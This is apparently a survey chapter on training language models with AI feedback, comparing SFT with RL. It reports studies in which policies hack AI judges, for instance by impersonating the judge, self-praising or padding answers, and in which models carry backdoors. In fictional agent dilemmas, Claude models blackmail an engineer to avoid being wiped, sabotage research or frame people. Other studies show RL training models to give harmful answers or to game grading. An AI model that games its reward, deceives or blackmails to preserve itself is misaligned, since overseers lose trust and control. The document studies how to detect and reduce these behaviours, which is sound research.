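If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of the gain in score is real. This kind of noise makes the score overstate progress, but it can't make quality fall as the score rises. That can happen only if the errors grow as the policy changes. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were consistently better may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

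### How quality rises and then falls

To measure this effect without paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated its "gold" scores as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO on a smaller model's scores while tracking the gold score. Because a model supplied the labels, the design resembles RLAIF with a reward model.

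The gold score rose at first and then fell, closely following the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_init)

R is the gain in gold score, π_init is the policy before RL, and α and β are fitted constants. The formula breaks down very close to the starting point. It puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The gain falls to zero when d is 2.7 times d*, or when the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values), the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and falls to zero at 148.

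Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. A larger policy started out better but overoptimised about as much as a smaller one. A KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the start, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. A policy can therefore overfit to preferences even when it trains on fixed pairs.

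Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. In the idealised model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, training reveals nothing about an answer that appears in no comparison. The policy can then do no better than choose the best of the answers that do appear, and the best of n random draws improves only in proportion to √(log n). The achievable gain grows roughly as

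√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising K much above log M brings no further benefit and risks reward hacking. If the gain followed √(log M) exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, or about 95% when they added noise to the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the result may not hold exactly for RL.

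### When the policy outgrows the judge

Kenton and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their mathematics runs, where the reward was the share of eight votes from a smaller Gemini model that stayed frozen throughout training. On its own, this judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. After SFT, the policy started RLAIF slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it. The RLAIF runs used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

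The team tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. If the policy then learns to make its solutions more convincing without solving more problems, the judge might accept 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The coefficient would fall to 0.20, while the acceptance rate would rise from 75% to 96%.

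In the RLAIF runs, the reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The policy's accuracy rose at first and then fell. By 30% of the way into training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| Training | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
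|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| RLAIF with an opposing critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Most developers who need an AI judge have no known answers to check against, so they couldn't tell which checkpoint reached 72.6%. The decline after the peak may therefore hurt their results more than the difference between the peaks suggests.

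### Why held-out problems don't reveal it

The AI judge's reward had a smaller gap between training and validation than the program's verifiable reward, so the judge looked better by the usual test for overfitting. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot for the verifiable reward but only a little for the judge's. The policy also hacked the judge sooner.

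The researchers suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain questions, while a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question. A policy that has memorised how to solve one geometry problem does little better on the next, but a phrase that leads the judge to favour an answer in geometry probably works in algebra too. The researchers call this an intuitive explanation and have not yet tested it.

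The gap between training and validation scores can be small even when the policy is reward hacking, because the same judge scores both sets of problems. If the judge accepts 95% of solutions in each set but only 65% are correct (invented figures), the gap is zero. What the policy learned carries over to new problems, but part of it is how to get this judge to accept incorrect solutions. Detecting that requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

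### Adding a critic

In the runs with a critic, the policy also argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both the solution and the critique before voting. If the solution gets a share r of the votes, the critic's reward is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing the solver's tricks. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without one, and the higher peak closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the verifiable reward. The comparison is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the verifiable reward.

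The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented flaws, but letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable. Training with a critic also took more steps. The method's value is unknown for subjective tasks, where a judge may be less able to tell a sound criticism from a persuasive one.

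Simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. The model learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it scored them one at a time. This suggests a risk for RLAIF pipelines that rely on comparisons, although here the judge's choices set the reward directly, without a reward model.

### Copied errors and exploited errors

SFT passes on a teacher's errors at roughly the rate they occur. If 2% of the demonstrations contain a false claim of authority, a student that imitates them perfectly makes such claims in 2% of its answers. RL can make the errors much more common. If a policy already makes false claims in 2% of its answers, the judge adds 0.5 to the score of each of those answers, and the answers are otherwise equally good, then the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.1 makes false claims in 75% of its answers. The stock reassurance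 in *Constitutional AI*'s overtrained models may have spread in the same way.

RL in effect searches for the judge's errors by trying many answers. SFT on a fixed dataset can't do this because the student's own outputs don't affect its loss.

Copied errors can still be serious. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the teacher a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The student acquired the backdoor while becoming better at refusing ordinary harmful requests. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the student's training prompts, so the student didn't come across the flaw on its own.

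A student can also exploit a teacher if its own text influences the teacher's signal, as in on-policy distillation. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that students fell into loops, in one case repeating a stock phrase 149 times. Once a text is repetitive, the teacher also predicts more repetition, and sixteen repetitions made the measured divergence between student and teacher 63 times smaller. The student thus appeared to agree with its teacher without reasoning any better. Collecting the teacher's signals once and reusing them would prevent the student from influencing them, but *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that reuse makes the teacher's mistakes persist.

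SFT on answers chosen by a judge falls between imitating given answers and exploiting the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues found that quality also rose and then fell as n increased when they picked the highest-scoring answer from n samples. The KL divergence from the original model under this selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for the best of four and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Choosing from a handful of answers therefore does little to exploit the judge's errors.

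### Which biases a policy can exploit

If a judge favours everything the policy writes by the same amount, the bias has no effect on training, because only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. This limits the harm from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) notes that self-preference persists even when the judge isn't told who wrote an answer, and that some of it is legitimate because the judge's answer may be better.

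The strength of self-preference varies between judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in all the multimodal judges it tested, though little in GPT-4o. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma preferred smaller models from its own family 3.8 points more often than other judges did, and Llama 2.6 points more often, but Qwen 2.8 points less often. Self-preference can still distort training when the judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, or when some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's writing more than others do.

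Length is easier to exploit because the policy can change it freely, but not all judges prefer long answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One model picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. An older model did much better when the correct solution was verbose. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge they use.

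In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in an AI judge to see when a policy would learn to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's rubric scores and added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478, and did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to learn to exploit it. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after RL without a planted bias and 36.1 after RL with a bonus for self-praise.

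Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores and added a penalty for length. The model's answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty.

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including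 something, and training had produced longer answers with more false claims.

### When to stop without known answers

Overfitting to the judge doesn't show up in the training reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still at or near its peak at the end of training, although scores from the three frontier models had peaked much earlier. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

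A developer can have a stronger judge from another model family score the policy at intervals and stop training when that judge's scores begin to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and checks whether the second judge's scores diverge from the training judge's, because a fixed bias in either judge would only shift all of its scores by the same amount.

But a policy can fool the second judge too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with small judges that reason before scoring. The policies' deceptive answers earned high scores from a much stronger judge that had no direct part in their training. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

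Another signal comes from the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. The team ran each setting only once, and the method can't detect a flaw in the rubric.

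Training logs can also show when hacking begins. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training without being given the bias they had planted. Its best version estimated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Stopping training when a detector finds hacking may also work better than a KL penalty, which restricts useful changes too. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping this way gave Llama 2 7B a higher win rate than training with the penalty. That experiment used a conventional reward model, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

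## What imitation data teaches about values, and whether it survives RL

SFT on a fixed dataset gives a model no way to exploit a judge's errors, but the model can still learn something narrower than its developer intended. If a demonstration shows an AI agent declining to blackmail an engineer, the model might learn to respect people in general, or only that agents in this kind of story don't send threatening emails. Both lessons can reduce the SFT loss by the same amount. Kutasov and colleagues tested which training data teaches Claude models the broader lesson, and whether the effects last through RL.

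### Demonstrations of good conduct

Their main test puts the model in fictional dilemmas. It works as an agent with a goal and some tools, and it could protect the goal or itself by acting unethically. In one scenario, company emails reveal that an engineer is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

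The team blames a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model probably fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when it was given a name other than Claude.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, after SFT on different data.

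| SFT data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| Claude's own good choices in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Good choices that also discuss the ethics (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

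For the first dataset, the team sampled Claude's responses to dilemmas similar to those in the test, and an AI judge removed any in which Claude took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of the right choice had only a small effect. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well, perhaps because that model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations.

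For the second dataset, the team added instructions while sampling, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, then deleted them before training. Claude made the same choices but said more about its ethical obligations. (The discussion was part of the visible answer, because the team had turned off the model's hidden reasoning.)

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their comparison also varies how unusual the responses were for Claude. If Claude already made the right choice in 78% of the training dilemmas, as it did in the test, each filtered response carried only log₂(1/0.78), or 0.36 bits, about which choice was right. The added instructions produced responses that Claude would rarely have written otherwise, which gave SFT more to change. A control with equally unusual responses but no ethical discussion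 would show how much the reasons contributed.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only responds. One user, responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity, asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, discusses the trade-offs and suggests ways to speed up human decisions. These conversations don't look much like the test, but training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on it as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. They also gave the best result on a broader automated audit, where the test-like data brought no improvement.

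Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The advice data worked only because of its last step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit better. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting, so the gain didn't require a stronger teacher. The supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* also relied on self-revision.

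### Documents instead of conversations

A conversation shows what the model should do in one situation. To teach the constitution as a whole, the team also trained base models on synthetic documents that discuss it, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The loss is the same as in SFT, but the text isn't an answer to a prompt. The team then ran a short round of SFT on ordinary conversations so that the models could act as assistants.

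Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The stories describe a character's decisions and inner life as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know which features of the stories matter.

To compare formats, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and the answer contains the document's content. Training on documents taught the facts better and led the model to invent fewer, but the difference on open-ended questions was small. Their explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, while conversations mainly teach it how to use them. A conversation full of unfamiliar facts may therefore teach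 it that the assistant makes things up. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on new knowledge also suggest this risk.

The team argues that the models did more than memorise the constitution, because those that recalled more of it also did better on open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different numbers of documents, and more documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

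### The same demonstrations, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how documents can change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. The researchers wrote two specs that favoured cheeses such as cream cheese over cheeses such as Brie. One justified this by valuing affordability, and the other by a preference for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then used the same conversations about cheese for SFT on both copies.

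The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese demonstrations were consistent with either value, so the documents determined which value the model generalised from the demonstrations. The documents alone had a weaker effect.

The method also worked on dilemmas like Anthropic's. This time the spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgment, and the demonstrations were short conversations without tools.

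| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

SFT alone caught up on Qwen3-32B, but it needed about ten times as many demonstrations. Explanations in the spec also made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to reinterpret its own rules to justify harm. It did this 20% of the time with a spec of bare rules, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and 2% when they added reasons.

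In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result with the released models, but the cheese result was less reliable. They tested the two values on six other models and found six clear effects, one marginal effect and five that they couldn't distinguish from zero.

They also tested what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the documents. In their main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, totalling 190 million tokens including repeats. They then trained it on 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies led to the same crew. When the policies later called for different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the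 time. Replacing 164 of the demonstrations with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

Those 164 demonstrations were only 2% of the total, but no others distinguished the two policies, so nothing counteracted them. In conversation, the retrained model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to check whether SFT has changed them.

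### RL that rewards good behaviour

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives a rough idea of when RL should preserve what SFT has taught. For a given prompt, it changes the odds of misbehaviour as follows:

odds after RL = odds before RL × e^(Δr/β)

Δr is the reward for misbehaving minus the reward for behaving well. Suppose two models misbehave 22% and 3% of the time before RL, and RL finds the ideal policy (the reward differences here are invented). If Δr is −β, the rates fall to 9% and 1%, and the second model still misbehaves less often. If Δr is 0, nothing changes. If Δr is 5β, the rates rise to 98% and 82%, and most of the benefit of SFT disappears.

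Kutasov and colleagues tested the favourable case with four versions of a small Claude model. One had SFT on general conversations and agent tasks. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, then had SFT on either the same general data, harmless behaviour, or questions about the model's values. All four then had RL in environments meant to make the model harmless. The team doesn't specify whether the rewards came from an AI judge or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

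The versions that started out better aligned misbehaved less and showed more admirable behaviour throughout RL, so RL didn't make the earlier training redundant. In another experiment, a reduced version of Anthropic's usual alignment training lowered misbehaviour in the dilemmas only slightly before progress stopped. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to the RL environments helped somewhat, which fits the team's view that the original training was too narrow.

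This evidence comes from one developer and mostly from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are no longer current. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in these tests, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't believe the methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

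### RL for other skills

Developers also use RL to teach mathematics and programming, with rewards unrelated to values. The formula predicts no change if Δr is 0, but it applies only to the training prompts. A real network shares its parameters across tasks, so training on one task can change its behaviour on others.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found that documents about well-behaved AIs could have lasting effects. In 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, adding such documents cut misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. After SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without the added documents. DPO trained on fixed pairs of answers, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect survives RL in which the model keeps writing new ones.

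OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports such a test. OpenAI trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, one on their documents about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards for mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected direction. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the good documents had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. OpenAI used only one kind of document and no safety training, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's.

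How a model learns a task also affects how much charter documents influence its later choices. Baines and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 4 on crew assignments for which the charter and the lowest price gave the same answer. Charter documents raised the share of later choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task through SFT, but by only 8 when it learned through RL with a verifiable reward and no written reasoning. In separate runs with written reasoning, the RL-trained model sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

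### RL that rewards breaking the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, the values in a short constitution and then tried to remove them with more RL. They taught the constitution through documents, SFT and RLAIF, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging whether answers followed it. The models lied less on a test of honesty after documents and SFT, but the RLAIF stage undid most of this progress, and they ended up lying almost as often as before any of this training.

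Next, an AI judge rewarded the models for helping with harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but they still came to give harmful answers to 65% of the requests. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

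The constitution did have some lasting effect outside the behaviour that RL rewarded. The models learned to cheat at programming during RL on programming tasks with tests they could cheat. On unrelated text tasks, however, they still gamed the grading only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference. This seems to count against Li and colleagues' finding, but it is a weak test of whether ethical explanations help, because each version of the constitution had only one full training run and the reasons concerned American interests. The rule against harm, for instance, was justified by the need for the world to trust American AI.

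In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent a side effect of RL by first training a model on documents. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can also become deceptive or harmful elsewhere. Telling a model that cheating is acceptable during training can prevent this, perhaps because the model no longer associates cheating with being bad. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with a similar message, then ran RL that rewarded the model for passing a program's flawed tests.

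In conversation, the model defended the new view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The instruction, by contrast, worked as intended. In a separate experiment, documents did link cheating to particular ethical positions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one.

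### Values taught by RL

RL can also teach values that generalise, without new demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with difficult conversations and rewarded answers that showed traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations came with written criteria for each trait. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and scored an average of 9.1 points higher across all 53. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they compared.

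Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas, including tests for cheating on programming tasks. Training on a judge's reward can therefore affect behavior well beyond the training topic, as training on Claude's advice demonstrations did.

The traits also seemed to last. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without RL. This comparison can't show whether the smaller drop came from the beneficial rewards or from RL in general.

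None of these experiments compares a model trained to copy good answers with one trained on a judge's scores for the same prompts, after both have gone through the same later RL. Kutasov and colleagues come closest. They report that RL with suitable rewards on the prompts from their SFT experiments had similar effects, but they give no figures.

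## When the two stages together beat either one alone

If SFT and RL on the same prompts have similar effects, as Kutasov and colleagues report, a developer might be able to skip one of them. Researchers test this with ablations, repeating the training without one of the stages. A complete comparison needs at least three versions of a model, trained with SFT only, RL only, and SFT followed by RL. Few studies that use an AI judge include all three, and the most detailed evidence comes from training on mathematics with verifiable rewards.

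### A judge that reads the policy

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how OpenAI taught its o-series reasoning models, since superseded, to follow its safety policies. OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, it added the relevant part of the written policy to the instructions and sampled the model's reasoning and answer. A judge with access to the policy then filtered out the weaker examples. Before SFT, OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts but kept the reasoning about it, so the model had to learn the rules well enough to recall them. In the RL stage, the same judge, again with access to the policy, scored the model's new answers.

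In one example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy rules out helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI contrasts this with *Constitutional AI*, arguing that the written principles there were used only to produce training labels and that the model never learned the principles themselves. That argument overlooks the revised answers that *Constitutional AI* used for SFT, although those answers left out the reasoning that led to them.

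According to the paper's introduction, reproduced in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, the ablations showed that SFT gave the model a strong tendency to reason about the safety policy and that RL refined that reasoning. However, the judge had already filtered the SFT data, so even the version without RL used AI feedback. Comparing it with the full version therefore shows what the judge adds by providing rewards after it has filtered the data, not what a judge adds to ordinary demonstrations.

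OpenAI kept the same order in its later safe-completion training, which teaches models to help as fully as they safely can. It also used deliberative alignment to teach two models a policy against scheming. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Those figures don't separate the effects of the two stages, and OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests.

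### Safety training with one stage removed

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trains a model that handles images and text to check its own answer against a safety policy and then revise it. Across three jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the original model answered safely 43.9% of the time on average. RL alone raised this to 81.6% and SFT alone to 90.2%, while the model trained with both stages almost always answered safely.

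The largest difference came on an attack called MML-M, where the model answered safely 59.5% of the time after RL alone, 90.5% after SFT alone and 97.0% after both. Adding RL to SFT cut the unsafe answers left after SFT by about two thirds. RL alone probably did worse because the original model rarely checked its answers against a policy, which left RL with little of that behaviour to reinforce.

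*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also found that RL alone was not enough. Without an imitation stage, even a carefully designed reward left a safety gap of more than 10 percent at three model sizes.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that RL made reasoning models safer across many kinds of risk, whereas SFT on safety demonstrations could damage their reasoning, depending on the dataset. These models could already reason at length before the safety training, so they may have had less to gain from imitating demonstrations.

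A program usually can't check whether an answer is safe by matching it with a known solution, so safety rewards tend to depend on a model's judgment. That makes these studies closer to RLAIF than the mathematics experiments are. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from answers that a model rates highly but that aren't safer, particularly if the evaluator resembles the model that supplied the reward.

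Nor does a second stage always help. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, RLAIF undid most of the earlier gain in honesty.

### Making good answers common enough to reward

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a group of answers only if some pass and some fail. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A group of eight attempts is useful for training when it contains both successes and failures. The chance of this is 0.8% when the model's success rate is 0.1%, 8% when it is 1%, and 94% when it is 30%. Demonstrations that raise the success rate from 0.1% to 30% therefore make almost 120 times as many groups useful. The chance falls to 34% at a success rate of 95%.

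In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general model whose pretraining included little mathematical reasoning. After SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, about 60% of the model's answers earned the reward at the start of RL, and the share kept rising. With two methods that introduced demonstrations during RL instead of beforehand, the share began close to zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps.

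With an AI judge's graded scores, GRPO can update the model even when all the answers are bad. Demonstrations still help in this case because they give the judge good answers to choose.

Developers can also supply the missing answers during RL. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with safe reference answers. For Qwen3-8B, these answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7% and reduced the average safety error from 5.2% to 2.4%. They were not enough to make the model useful, because it still refused 14.4% of harmless requests. Further changes to the training cut that to 1.2%.

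### Software bugs that weakened SFT

Many researchers have tried mixing the two signals to improve on SFT followed by RL. LUFFY, for example, adds a teacher's solutions to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. ReLIFT switches to SFT on problems that the model can't solve. Jiang and colleagues say that another mixed method, SRFT, avoids the inefficiencies of sequential training.

Limozin and colleagues found that two software bugs had weakened the SFT models in several of the comparisons that supported mixed methods. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the software splits it into parts and adds up their gradients, which code called the optimizer uses to update the model. From September 2024, if the optimizer ran on the main processor to save memory, DeepSpeed passed it only the first part's gradients.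 In a batch of eight parts, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect.

The other bug affected how the software averaged the loss. It averaged each part of the batch separately and then averaged the results, regardless of how many tokens each part contained. If one part has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller part counts five times as much as it should.

Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0% on six benchmarks. Fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4%. The mixed methods ran on software that didn't use DeepSpeed, so this bug lowered only the scores of the SFT models they were compared with. SRFT's advantage came instead from an SFT baseline trained at a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. When the team repeated that baseline, it scored 5.5 points lower than SFT with the usual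 settings.

The corrected comparison used about 46,000 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions that a program had verified. RL ran for 500 steps, with eight answers per problem and a verifiable reward. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 43.7% |
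| LUFFY, repeated by the team | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT, repeated by the team | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| Best published score for a mixed method | 53.2% (SRFT) | 21.5% (HPT) |

RL added 4.8 points to SFT for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama. The team trained each of its own pipelines with three random seeds, and the averages varied by less than a point. It ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, but the gaps are much larger than that variation.

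Qwen also improved outside mathematics, from 52.4% after SFT to 59.9% after RL, though SRFT's published score was higher, at 62.5%. More than two thirds of the improvement came from GPQA-Diamond, where the SFT model had scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. RL may therefore have fixed a problem with long or badly formatted answers as well as improving the model's reasoning.

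With a learning rate five times higher, 50 steps of RL raised Qwen's mathematics score to 55.6%, achieving 3.4 points of the full 4.8-point gain. With this shorter RL stage, the whole pipeline used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY and about two fifths as much as ReLIFT. Yu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues that recommends this approach, with most of the emphasis on SFT and a light round of RL to refine the result.

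The main comparisons include no run with RL alone, so they show that adding RL improved on SFT alone, but not how much the SFT stage contributed. The SFT-only model was also trained with less compute than the model that went on to RL. More SFT, or SFT on the model's own correct answers, might have closed some of the gap. None of the original papers tried a mixed method after a properly trained SFT stage, where it could still be useful.

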